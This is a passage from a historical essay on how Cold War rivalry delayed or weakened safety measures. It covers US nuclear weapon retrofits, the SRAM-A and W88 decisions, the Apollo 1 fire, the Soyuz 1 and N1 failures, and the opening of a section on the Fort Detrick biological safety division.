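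The best evidence that the arms race slowed the upgrades is that the Pentagon, in its official reply, ranked new weapons above safety repairs. It wanted new weapons mainly because of the Soviet Union. The Drell panel confirmed the ranking in 1990, finding that the improvement program had given priority within its budget to producing new weapons, and that officials during the Cold War had treated safety as less urgent than range, payload and explosive power. Even the Pentagon's safety policy asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements".

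The Soviet threat's influence on these delays is still implied rather than stated. Neither Stevens nor the Drell panel quotes an official who gave that threat as the reason for postponing a retrofit, and the panel's remarks about the Cold War are the later judgment of outside experts.

Money was the next obstacle. On April 16, 1980, Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, told the House Armed Services Committee that the funds requested for the program were not in the budget. He hoped they would be included for fiscal year 1982. Stevens gives no reason for the omission, so it could reflect a wish to save money, the priority given to new weapons, or both.

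The government began modifying weapons in 1984. A year later a presidential task group under William Clark, Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, reviewed the management of the weapons program. It noted that the technical means of improving safety had existed since 1973 and called the 11-year wait "distressing".

The timing fits the race argument poorly. Sandia's managers rejected the retrofits in 1974, when relations with the Soviet Union were relatively good, and the first modifications came during Reagan's arms buildup. If fear of the Soviet Union had been the only cause, the retrofits would more likely have been approved in 1974 and rejected during the buildup. Larger military budgets in the 1980s may have made it easier to pay for both new weapons and retrofits.

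### Other reasons for resistance

Some of the resistance came from a dispute over who was in charge. Civilian agencies designed and built the weapons, but the armed services held most of them. Stevens describes an Army safety official who opposed almost any civilian role in the safety of weapons in military hands and used the Pentagon's clearance process to block agreements. The two sides spent about 13 years negotiating a memorandum on their shared responsibilities. It took effect in January 1983.

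Others disagreed in good faith about the danger. After Sandia briefed the Air Force's inspector general in 1980 and 1981, he asked a consultant, Harold Smith, to check its findings. Smith thought a damaged weapon would almost certainly short out and become inoperable, which made the problem one of reliability rather than safety. Stevens calls this view incredibly naive, but officials who accepted it had a reason, independent of the Soviet Union, to reject the retrofits.

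The effect of military readiness is clearest in a smaller dispute over the B61-5, the first bomb with the new electrical system. In 1977 the Air Force wanted to carry it on the F-4, an older fighter that could not send the bomb the right signals after takeoff. At the Air Force's request, Sandia had put a switch on the outside of the bomb that bypassed one of its two main safety devices. Under the proposed rules, crews would have set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and left it there as long as the aircraft was on alert.

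Sandia objected that this defeated much of the purpose of the new design. Electrical faults had occurred on F-4s in the previous four years, and one had operated a safety component in a bomb. Leon Smith, the Sandia director who took part in the review, thought crews could wait until the last opportunity before takeoff and still meet the required launch time. The reviewers nevertheless recommended the rules, and the military gave up safety for readiness.

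### What replacement achieved by 1990

At the beginning of 1990, 52 percent of the weapons in the stockpile had the modern electrical system and 25 percent had insensitive high explosive, according to the Drell panel. The electrical system had entered service in 1977 and the explosive in 1979.

The preference for replacement was harder to defend because new weapons did not arrive on time and were not always safer. The B77, a new bomb with both features, was so expensive that the government canceled it in December 1977. Designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory blamed Sandia's electrical system for the cost, but Stevens writes that later reviews attributed it to the many new technologies throughout the bomb.

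Some new warheads also lacked safety features that engineers already knew how to build. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder graded the whole stockpile for Congress in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991). The table draws on his grades and includes a third feature, a fire-resistant pit, whose metal shell can hold molten plutonium during a long aircraft fuel fire.

| Warhead | Weapon | Entered stockpile | Modern electrical system | Insensitive explosive | Fire-resistant pit |
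|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W69 | SRAM-A bomber missile | 1972 | No | No | No |
| W76 | Trident I submarine missile | 1979 | Yes | No | No |
| W70-3 | Lance battlefield missile | 1981 | No | No | No |
| B83 | Strategic bomb | 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W87 | MX land-based missile | 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| W88 | Trident II submarine missile | 1990 | Yes | No | No |

The W70-3 entered the stockpile nine years after Sandia developed the electrical system, but it had none of the three features. Waiting for the next generation of weapons therefore did not guarantee safety.

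### The SRAM-A missile

The Air Force's short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A, caused the most concern. B-52 bombers on alert carried it, and its W69 warhead had neither remedy. The Drell panel described two accidents that could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. A bomber might catch fire while its crew practiced starting the engines, or another aircraft might crash into a line of loaded bombers parked near the runway.

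Experts had warned about the SRAM-A missile since 1974. After Sandia's briefings in the early 1980s, the Air Force improved its firefighting and its procedures for starting engines, but it left the missile on alert. Taking the missile off the bombers required no redesign, so cost does not explain this decision well. But removing it would have made the Air Force less ready for a sudden war with the Soviet Union. The SRAM-A is therefore a stronger case of implied influence than the retrofits.

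In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president of Sandia, asked the Energy Department's acting head of weapons programs, Troy Wade, to bring senior officials to the laboratory for a briefing. He got no reply. Three weeks later Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the issue with the department's undersecretary, who agreed it was serious, thought both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, and named Wade as the right person to deal with it. Stevens describes the subsequent correspondence between Wade and the Pentagon as evasive.

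That July a review group led by Gordon Moe, a defense contractor, told the Energy Department that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials resolved the known problems. Welber sent one more letter before he retired in 1989. His staff had drafted it for the undersecretary, but he softened it and sent it to Wade instead to preserve good relations. This letter also went unanswered.

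The warning got past these officials because of a chance visit by Senator John Glenn, who came to New Mexico in April 1989 to campaign for a colleague. Glenn heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the new energy secretary, James Watkins. The department then hired Moe to brief Watkins and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy to attend. Sandia's new president, Al Narath, who had argued against the retrofits in 1974, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting the same day and approved the trip only after some discussion.

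The Pentagon's senior atomic energy official, Robert Barker, then required a study to quantify the risk. Sandia had long argued that the risk could not be reliably quantified because nobody could predict how the old hardware would behave in a fire. In July 1990 the study found that the missile's safety was inadequate, which in practice supported Sandia.

By then Cheney had already ordered the SRAM-A missiles off the alert bombers. The directors of the three weapons laboratories had told Congress that spring that they were concerned about the missile, and The Washington Post had published a series of articles on warhead safety in late May. Cheney gave the order in June and made it permanent in December.

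The end of the Cold War probably made it easier to take the missile off alert, since the Berlin Wall had fallen seven months earlier. But Cheney had learned of the problem in 1989 and left the missile on alert through the winter. The immediate pressure came from Congress and the press, which suggests that secrecy had also helped keep it on alert. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush canceled the SRAM II, which was supposed to replace the missile. Sandia's managers had said 17 years earlier that new weapons would solve the safety problems of old ones.

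### Weak safety reviews

The Drell panel blamed much of the delay on how the government reviewed safety. It was concerned that serious issues had gone unattended for at least a decade after officials knew about them. The reviews were far from independent. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that service.

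Earlier reviews had produced only partial reforms. Clark's task group led Congress to create the Nuclear Weapons Council, which had two members from the Pentagon and one from the Energy Department. Moe's group led to a safety committee under the council, but the committee's chairman was a one-star admiral and some of its members were two-star officers. The Drell panel thought this difference in rank could threaten the chairman's career. The top weapons post at the Energy Department had been vacant or filled by an acting official for more than three years.

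The panel recommended that teams from outside each weapon's design group search for dangers, and that a senior advisory committee report directly to the two secretaries. It also wanted the Energy Department's representative to chair the council whenever it discussed safety. It saw no technical reason to delay putting the modern electrical system in every weapon.

New computer simulations had shown that some warheads were more likely to produce a nuclear explosion in an accident than designers had believed. The panel praised the government for quickly modifying nuclear artillery shells that had a serious safety problem, but did not explain why this repair went faster than the others.

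### The W88 decision

The retrofits concerned old weapons, but in 1983 the government also chose conventional high explosive over the safer insensitive kind for a new warhead, the W88. The Navy was developing the Trident II, a submarine missile that could carry eight W88s. The Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use insensitive high explosive. A 1983 understanding between the Pentagon and the Energy Department required it in new weapons unless the design and military requirements made conventional explosive necessary. The officials responsible for the W88 decided that this exception applied.

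The Drell panel described what the safer explosive would have cost. The Navy could have accepted any one of three losses:

- about 10 percent of the missile's maximum range
- one of its eight warheads
- a modest part of each warhead's explosive power

The Navy wanted full range with a full load because a shorter range would have left it with fewer targets within reach or less ocean to hide its submarines in. John Harvey, a Stanford physicist, traced this requirement to the Soviet Union in an account by the Stanford University News Service. The missile had to destroy Soviet missile silos and underground command centers from waters far from Soviet territory, so it needed powerful warheads and a range of at least 4,100 nautical miles. A 10 percent loss of range would have been about 400 nautical miles.

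The designers also had to fit the missile into the submarine's launch tubes, whose size was already fixed, so they put the third-stage rocket motor in the middle of the ring of warheads. The motor's propellant could detonate. If someone dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might explode and throw fragments into the surrounding warheads, setting off their conventional explosive.

A safer propellant was also available. Using it in the third stage would have reduced the missile's range by 100 to 150 nautical miles, or less than 4 percent. With both changes, an accident that detonated the motor and then the warheads would have been much less likely.

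Officials replied that the safer explosive would have made little difference because missile submarines spend most of their time at sea or at isolated bases, far from the runways and aircraft fuel that endangered bombs. According to the Drell panel, the officials of 1983 considered the safety advantage minor "to the point of insignificance". Their argument was reasonable for missiles on patrol but weaker for missiles being loaded by crane, because the Navy loaded them with the warheads already attached, at bases near Seattle and Jacksonville.

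The W88 is the clearest case in this period of the United States making a specific sacrifice in safety to meet a requirement about Soviet targets. Harvey said designers had maximized capability and survivability "at some arguably increased safety risk". But he was an outside analyst speaking ten years later, and the officials who made the choice apparently did not think they were giving up much safety. The evidence therefore falls just short of stated influence.

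Following the Drell panel's report, the Navy addressed the loading hazard by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube. Kidder wrote that this removed the danger of a motor explosion setting off the warheads during loading. The new procedure did not make the explosive safer, and crews still had to handle the warheads. But it shows that the Navy had always had a way to reduce the danger without making the missile less capable.

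### The dispute over a redesign

The Drell panel left open whether the government should redesign the Trident II or continue production. The answer depended partly on nuclear testing, because a warhead with a different explosive was essentially a new design, and designers wanted to test it before trusting it.

In July 1991 Kidder estimated that 10 to 20 nuclear tests would be enough to develop safer warheads for the Trident and Minuteman missiles. Other weapons without the two main remedies were due for retirement or likely to go into storage. Two months later Bush withdrew most tactical nuclear weapons and took the bombers off alert. In a December update, Kidder narrowed the estimate to 11 to 13 tests for all three remaining missile warheads, assuming the Rocky Flats plant reopened. Upgrading only the Minuteman III and Trident II would take six to eight tests.

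These numbers mattered politically because many countries wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests. Von Hippel writes that in 1990 warhead safety became the American weapons laboratories' leading argument against a ban, after earlier arguments about Soviet cheating and the reliability of old warheads. The laboratories had sound technical reasons for concern, but they also had an interest in more testing, which means that a safety argument, like a race argument, can serve as a pretext.

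Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear weapons safety*, found that making Trident safer would cost several billion dollars and require a few tests, with only minor effects on military operations. Their earlier report for Stanford had examined seven options, which would have cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion and caused delays of two to five years. They thought the end of the Cold War had made the sacrifice easier, because arms treaties were likely to remove four of the eight warheads on each missile anyway. This would free enough weight for safety improvements without reducing the missile's range.

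They also estimated that an accident releasing ten kilograms of plutonium at one of the two submarine bases might cause between 20 and 3,000 additional cancer deaths over 30 years, compared with about 750 from natural radiation in the same area and period. Cleaning up a city could cost billions of dollars, and they thought public anger might end the Trident program, whose capability the designers had tried to protect.

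Officials decided that a redesign was not worth the price. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a paper for the activist group Tri-Valley CAREs, collects their testimony. John Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official, told a House panel in 1993 that changing the W88's explosive would cost more than $3 billion and not be worthwhile. Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile program, said there would be "no gain in safety." Mitchell's claim is hard to accept literally, since the other explosive is much harder to detonate. Deutch's claim is more plausible, particularly after the change in loading.

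Drell also came to oppose redesigning the nuclear parts of existing warheads. In a later paper with Peurifoy, who had campaigned for safety upgrades for two decades, he argued that engineers should not alter a certified nuclear design if they could no longer test it. They acknowledged that some safety questions about Trident remained. If these proved serious, they preferred to change the missile, for example by shielding the third-stage motor or using the safer propellant. They believed that a test ban and a stronger effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would do more for safety than new warheads.

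This argument differed from the one Sandia's managers had made in 1974. Adding the electrical system to old bombs had never required nuclear tests, and Drell and Peurifoy did not defend the earlier delay. Their position also shows how a delay can become permanent. In 1983 designers could have chosen the safer explosive and tested the result, but ten years later the same improvement would have required building a new warhead and resuming nuclear tests.

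The W88 still uses conventional explosive and lacks a fire-resistant pit, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site run by enthusiasts. It has had the modern electrical system from the start. A U.S. Navy budget document for fiscal year 2016 described a study of a shared nuclear package for the W88 and an Air Force warhead, whose aims included better safety. Two years later the Navy was paying to replace the W88's arming, fuzing and firing system, partly to improve safety, but this work covered only the warhead's electrical parts and not its explosive.

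### What a record without a nuclear accident can prove

No American nuclear weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident. The Drell panel found that no accident had scattered plutonium between 1968, when the airborne alert ended, and 1990. The postponed upgrades therefore caused no known disaster, but the delay left people near bases and flight paths exposed for years to a risk that the government knew how to reduce.

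The lack of an accidental nuclear explosion is only weak evidence that the old weapons were safe enough to justify delaying the upgrades. Mello counts 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a one-in-50 chance of causing a nuclear explosion, which is 20,000 times the risk allowed by the 1968 standard, there would still have been a 52 percent chance that none did. The evidence is weaker still because many weapons of the early 1950s had removable nuclear cores and could not have produced a nuclear explosion without them.

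The record on plutonium is similarly inconclusive. If accidents that scattered plutonium happened once every 20 years on average, there would be a one-in-three chance of 22 years without any. The clean record after 1968 is also partly due to the end of the airborne alert, which stopped the flights that had led to the accidents at Palomares and Thule. It is therefore weak evidence of how the older warheads would have behaved in another crash.

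Without knowing how likely an accident was, nobody can calculate how many lives the retrofits would have saved or whether a $3 billion redesign was good value. *Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a Stanford study, acknowledges that no one can reliably estimate the probability of a serious accident. If an accident would cost $10 billion, for example, a $3 billion redesign would pay for itself only if it reduced the probability of one over the weapon's lifetime by at least 30 percentage points. A cheap change in procedure would pay for itself with a much smaller reduction.

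The Drell panel concluded that the people responsible for a weapon should have to prove it was safe before deploying it, rather than rely on a lack of evidence of danger. It also wanted any serious doubts to reach the secretaries of defense and energy. Fowler had made a similar request in 1974, when he urged that the secretary of defense be told about the risk.

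## Apollo and Soyuz, 1961–1969

The delay in upgrading American warheads never led to a nuclear explosion, so its harm can only be estimated as a probability. In the race to the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union both skipped precautions, and each had a fatal accident in 1967. A fire killed three American astronauts on the launch pad in January, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in April when his parachutes failed. Neither country flew a crew in its new spacecraft for at least 18 months afterward. The United States still reached the Moon well before the Soviet Union could have.

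### How the race set the dates

Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961. Eight days later, President John F. Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a Moon landing. In May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing by the end of the decade, so the American deadline came directly from the rivalry.

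*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' report on its inquiry into the fire, acknowledged the attention paid to national prestige but defended the date as essential to efficient management. It argued that without a schedule, the program would need ever more time and money.

The Soviet Union committed to a Moon landing more than three years after Kennedy did, a decision the historian Asif Siddiqi describes in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. In May 1964 an American Saturn I rocket put a test version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit, which alarmed Soviet managers. Sergei Korolev, the country's leading spacecraft designer, used the moment to win Nikita Khrushchev's approval that August. Korolev had already formally warned the commission in charge of the defense industry about Apollo, according to Invention & Technology's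 *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon*.

A year later Korolev wrote that he and his colleagues were "extremely alarmed" and asked the government to concentrate its resources on his giant Moon rocket, the N1. He was using the American threat to ask for more money, not to propose cutting back on safety. Siddiqi quotes the letter in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history published by NASA, and notes that Korolev also wanted to keep his monopoly on crewed spaceflight.

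The Soviet dates also had a domestic origin. In October 1965 the government ordered a crewed flight around the Moon, and the space program's leaders hoped to do it by November 1967, the 50th anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. Soviet enterprises had to present the Communist Party with a "gift" on such occasions. Siddiqi writes that the end of the decade meant little to them by comparison. The anniversary would have created pressure even without Apollo, although American progress made a success in space a more valuable gift.

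### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, planned for the next month. They were sealed in their capsule on top of the rocket at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. In space the pressure would have been only 5 pounds per square inch. On the launch pad, the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air, so materials that normally burn slowly would burn violently.

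At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire. Investigators never proved what had ignited it, but the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* identified an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable cause. Flames spread quickly through combustible material in the cabin, and the pressure burst the cabin about 15 seconds after the first report. The three men soon lost consciousness and died from breathing toxic gases.

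The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions it took at least 90 seconds to open. Workers outside needed almost five minutes to reach the crew, and the first firefighters arrived after nearly nine.

NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch like the ones on its earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft, but decided against it because it might open by accident in space. It also left out a fire extinguishing system, partly because the fumes might harm the crew. In both cases engineers weighed one danger to the astronauts against another, and the Senate committee found no neglect in these choices.

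The amount of combustible material was harder to excuse. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, reviewed for NASA the research on cabin atmospheres. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of NASA's history of the launch center, he warned that most fabrics, even some supposedly flameproof ones, would burn violently in pure oxygen. Yet nobody classified the January test as hazardous, and no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by.

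Complacency was the only explanation the Senate committee could find. NASA had used pure oxygen throughout Mercury and Gemini without a disaster, and its officials believed they had removed every source of ignition from the Apollo cabin. The astronauts had not recognized the danger either. Two days after the Apollo fire, another fire in pure oxygen killed two airmen in an Air Force test chamber in Texas. The people running that chamber had no Moon deadline to meet, which supports the view that engineering habit was a large part of the problem.

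### Signs of haste at NASA

The capsule had reached NASA with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery. Staff received a 209-page revision of the test procedure at 5:30 p.m. the day before the test. They started the test on an oral agreement, although nobody had completed and signed the required list of conditions for starting.

The review board concluded that the late revision had not contributed to the fire. It attributed the wider problems to program management and to NASA's relations with its contractor. Neither the board's findings nor the Senate report cites competition with the Soviet Union as a cause, although these problems look like signs of a rushed program.

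The best evidence that the schedule affected safety comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule included improvements based on new knowledge. Some of that knowledge had been available at the time of the fire, he said, but NASA could not incorporate it "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing as much combustible material as possible, though he also mentioned knowledge gained after the fire, so it is not certain which kind the example illustrated. Webb cited the schedule, not the Soviet Union, so Apollo 1 is a case of implied influence. It is a strong case because Kennedy had set the schedule to beat the Soviet Union.

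The contractor's poor work is a competing explanation for the fire. North American Aviation built the capsule, and the review board found faults in its design, wiring and quality control. Investigators also found a wrench socket left inside. In December 1965 a team under Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, sent the company a harsh critique of its management. NASA witnesses testified that those problems had no connection with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because the capsule had been on the production line during the review. They also suspected that the company had not feared losing the work, since NASA seemed to have no other supplier.

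NASA had not told Congress about the critique. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, officials replied that they knew of no such report. Congress eventually obtained a copy from an unofficial source. Secrecy had kept Congress, which funded Apollo, from learning that the program's largest contractor was in trouble. The motive here seems to have been to protect the agency and the company rather than to hide anything from the Soviet Union.

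### Soyuz 1

Soviet officials saw the Apollo 1 fire as an American problem. In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, the Air Force general in charge of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the astronauts and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. His country was then preparing to put a man in the Soyuz, a new spacecraft that had failed all three of its uncrewed tests.

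| Test | What went wrong | What it meant for a crew |
|---|---|---|
| November 1966 | The spacecraft ran out of propellant for one set of engines, could not hold steady and did not survive its return | Many officials thought a pilot could have landed it |
| December 14, 1966 | The launch stopped at ignition. The escape rocket fired 27 minutes later and started a fire that destroyed the rocket and launch pad | The capsule landed safely, but one man on the ground died |
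| February 7, 1967 | The spacecraft could not turn its solar panels to the Sun. A hole opened in its base, and it sank in the Aral Sea | Loss of air would have killed the crew, who would not have worn spacesuits |

The obvious next step was another uncrewed test. Vasily Mishin, who had taken over Korolev's design bureau after Korolev died in January 1966, asked the engineers responsible for each system whether it was ready. Most recommended flying with a crew. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. He and two other officials spoke against the launch at different stages, but the majority overruled them, as Siddiqi reports in The Space Review's *Fifty years later*.

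The plan was also unusually ambitious for a first crewed flight. Vladimir Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three men would follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The two craft would dock, and two of the three men would cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits. But the hatch was so narrow that a cosmonaut in a suit could barely get out through it, and getting back in would be nearly impossible. In August 1966 Mishin and a deputy minister, aware of the hazard, had rejected a larger hatch for the first few ships, saying it would delay them by months. Instead, the designers moved the suits' life-support packs from the back to the waist.

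On April 14, 1967, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he lacked confidence in the flight but saw no "sufficiently weighty grounds to object". The commission in charge approved the launch on April 20.

Komarov took off on April 23. One of his two solar panels failed to open, which left him short of power, and two of the three systems for pointing the spacecraft stopped working. Controllers canceled Soyuz 2 and told him to come home. After one failed attempt, he aligned the craft by hand, a procedure no cosmonaut had practiced, and fired the engine to leave orbit. But the small parachute meant to pull out the main one was too weak to free it from its container. The reserve parachute tangled with the small one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometers per hour.

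The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the container and jammed the parachute inside. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer under Mishin, later described another explanation that circulated among his colleagues. In this version, factory workers had deviated from the approved process for heat-treating the capsule's protective coating, which left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Siddiqi found this explanation more likely in 2000 but left the question open in his 2017 account. He suggests that people at the factory kept quiet to protect their jobs.

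Under either explanation, Soyuz 2 had the same fault, and all four cosmonauts would probably have died if the mission had gone as planned. An uncrewed flight of one of these two ships would probably have exposed the fault without killing anyone. The three earlier tests could not have exposed it, because two capsules never made a normal descent and the hole in the third had equalized the pressure. The people who opposed the launch had not foreseen a parachute failure, but their case for more testing did not depend on predicting which part would fail.

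### How strong the evidence of political pressure is

Between March 1965 and April 1967 the Soviet Union flew no cosmonauts, while the United States flew ten crewed Gemini missions. Siddiqi considers this gap the main motive for the Soyuz 1 launch. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitry Ustinov, the party official who oversaw the space program, wanted a success as May Day and a meeting of communist leaders in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, approached.

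The evidence that they forced the decision is weaker. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*, by the space journalist Anatoly Zak, cites one Russian source for the claim that Ustinov personally pressed Mishin to launch before the Karlovy Vary meeting. An engineer who later emigrated also wrote that the party had ordered the flight, and he repeated a rumor that Mishin had objected. Siddiqi thinks it unlikely that Mishin refused. Mishin said in 1990 that superiors had always hurried his staff, but he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes. He had recommended the launch, so he had reason to deny this.

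Some of the impatience came from the cosmonauts. Mishin's notes record that in January 1967, before the third failed test, Komarov urged a rapid move to crewed flights. Chertok heard the same from Gagarin, Komarov's backup. Kamanin was even pleased that the uncrewed ships had run into trouble, because it seemed to show that spacecraft needed pilots. Zak adds in Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* that these men had taken great risks on earlier missions and come home safely.

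No known document contains an order to launch by a certain date or cites the American lead as a reason to skip another test. Siddiqi argues that explicit orders were hardly necessary. When Brezhnev or Ustinov complained about the lack of successes, designers understood that their jobs might be at stake. Soyuz 1 therefore counts as a case of implied influence, although the pressure came from anniversaries and internal politics as well as Apollo.

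A much more dramatic version of the story has little support. *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, claims that Komarov knew he would die, flew to save Gagarin's life and, after a tearful call from the Soviet premier, cursed his superiors as he fell. Wolchover's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* (2011) traces these claims to a single former KGB officer, whom historians could not verify. Transcripts of the flight show a calm pilot and no such call. The antennas he would have needed to radio the ground during the final descent were in the lines of the parachutes that never opened properly. One of the biographers, writing in SpaceNews, accepted that the book probably contained mistakes but maintained that political pressure had rushed the spacecraft, a claim that agrees with Siddiqi's account.

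### The untested first stage of the N1

The Soviet program also skipped an expensive test of its Moon rocket, the N1. The N1's first stage had 30 engines with about 150 tons of thrust each, while the American Saturn V's had five with about 690 tons each. If each engine worked 99 percent of the time, all five Saturn V engines would work on 95 percent of flights, but all 30 N1 engines would work on only 74 percent. Soviet engineers also had to keep the 30 engines in balance and prevent one failure from spreading to the others.

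Engineers could have studied these problems by firing the complete stage while it was held down on the ground. That would have required a costly new test facility, and Korolev decided not to build one. His longtime deputy Leonid Voskresensky opposed the decision so fiercely that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Korolev later apologized, but Voskresensky resigned in 1964.

All four launches failed before the first stage had finished burning. RussianSpaceWeb dates them to February 21 and July 3, 1969, June 27, 1971, and November 23, 1972. The first rocket was lost 69 seconds after liftoff. The second fell back and destroyed one of the two launch pads less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched. None carried cosmonauts. In May 1974 the government dismissed Mishin and effectively ended the landing program, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*.

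Siddiqi attributes the missing test to a lack of money and time. Apollo partly explains the shortage of time. Money was short largely because the Soviet Union was spending heavily to match American nuclear missiles. The military controlled most space funding and disliked the Moon program. Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky told fellow officers in 1965 that the country could not afford it. The N1 is another case of implied influence, but it involved two races as well as ordinary thrift.

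Rivalry between Soviet designers wasted resources that might have gone to testing. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine builder, fell out with Korolev over which propellants the N1 should use, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a newcomer to rocket engines. Glushko then joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, and in 1967 they won approval for a competing Moon rocket, which the government soon canceled. The project to fly around the Moon also remained separate from the landing program, with its own rocket and spacecraft.

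Personal loyalty could also cause delays. Korolev chose a heavy guidance system for the spacecraft that would fly around the Moon. His old ally Nikolay Pilyugin had designed it, and Korolev's own engineers had warned him that it would delay the project by two or three years. The Soviet program often accepted long delays for reasons unrelated to safety, even though the leadership was in a hurry.

### What the repairs cost

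After the fire NASA postponed crewed flights indefinitely but went ahead with uncrewed ones. By late February 1967 about 1,500 people were supporting the investigation, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. NASA then strictly limited combustible material in the cabin, which the Senate committee considered the most important improvement. Engineers also designed a hatch that opened outward quickly, added emergency oxygen and modified the capsule so that it could hold ordinary air on the launch pad. Launch crews began training for emergencies.

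A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the hazards in the Apollo capsule. NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost rose from $22.718 billion in 1966 to $23.190 billion in May 1967, an increase of $472 million, or about 2 percent. Most of the increase came from stretching out the launch schedule, and it had no immediate effect on the agency's budget. Congress cut NASA's 1968 request by $511 million, but only about $50 million of that came from Apollo.

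Crewed Apollo flights resumed in October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire. The Soyuz redesign took about as long, 18 months according to StarDate, and a cosmonaut flew the new version that same October. Engineers had made its parachute container larger and conical, polished the walls, and added an emergency system to release the small parachute. No comparable figure for the Soviet cost is available.

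The fire also led to more oversight. NASA set up a flight safety office independent of the flight program's managers. In NASA's budget law for fiscal year 1968, Congress ordered the agency to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to review its plans and warn its administrator about hazards. The panel made oversight more independent, but it could only give advice, and the administrator was also responsible for meeting the Moon deadline.

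### Whether safety would have lost the race

The Senate committee wrote that safety had to come first "even at the expense of target dates", though it would regret missing the deadline. Brooke and Percy went further and said that delaying the landing into the 1970s for the sake of safety would not be a political or technical disaster. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

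The Apollo program continued while crewed flights were stopped. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and an uncrewed lunar lander followed in January 1968. The Soviet Union was also far behind. Even if the N1 rocket had succeeded on its first two launches in 1969, a Soviet landing would have been at least two years away, because engineers had yet to test the lander and the ship that would carry the crew. The United States could probably have spent another year or more on safety and still landed first.

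American officials could not have been sure of this in 1967. The CIA learned of the N1 explosion of July 1969 within two days, but the public knew so little about the Soviet program that the newscaster Walter Cronkite said in 1974 that the Russians had never been in the race. In *Fighting Each Other*, Siddiqi (2014) quotes the remark as an example of how well the Soviet Union had hidden its program.

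The race to fly around the Moon was much closer, and the Soviet Union lost it because of safety concerns. Siddiqi thinks that in mid-1968 the Soviet Union still had a real chance to go first. It planned to send two cosmonauts in early December, just ahead of Apollo 8. But the uncrewed test flights in September and November had serious failures on the way back to Earth, and officials called off the crewed mission. Apollo 8 circled the Moon at Christmas. The Soviet officials who had accepted a similar risk with Soyuz 1 refused it this time, even though an American launch was only weeks away.

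Webb's testimony implies that some of the improvements NASA made after the fire would have required a major change in the schedule if NASA had made them earlier. Apollo's later success therefore doesn't prove that preventing the fire would have been quick or cheap. But the fire killed three men and disrupted the schedule anyway.

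## Biological weapons and biodefense laboratories

The American biological weapons program, which ran from 1943 to 1969, had a safety division within months of opening, whereas NASA paid for fire safety in the Apollo cabin after three astronauts had died there. The division's staff developed many of the precautions that laboratories still use, partly with money from the race with the Soviet Union. The Soviet program grew much larger in secret, and an anthrax leak from one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 60 people. When the United States built many new laboratories for defense after 2001, it did not cut safety, but oversight failed to grow with the work.

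### Fort Detrick's safety division

The Army opened Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland, because it feared that Germany and Japan would use germs as weapons. Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, dates the camp's safety division to August 1943. A year later the division had 86 people, 4 percent of everyone at the camp.

Detrick's leaders wanted to protect their trained staff, the town, and the program's secrecy. An infected worker who saw an outside doctor could have revealed the program, and an outbreak in Frederick would have brought publicity. Secrecy therefore gave managers a reason to prevent accidents, whereas at Hanford it had hidden hazards from people who might have demanded repairs.

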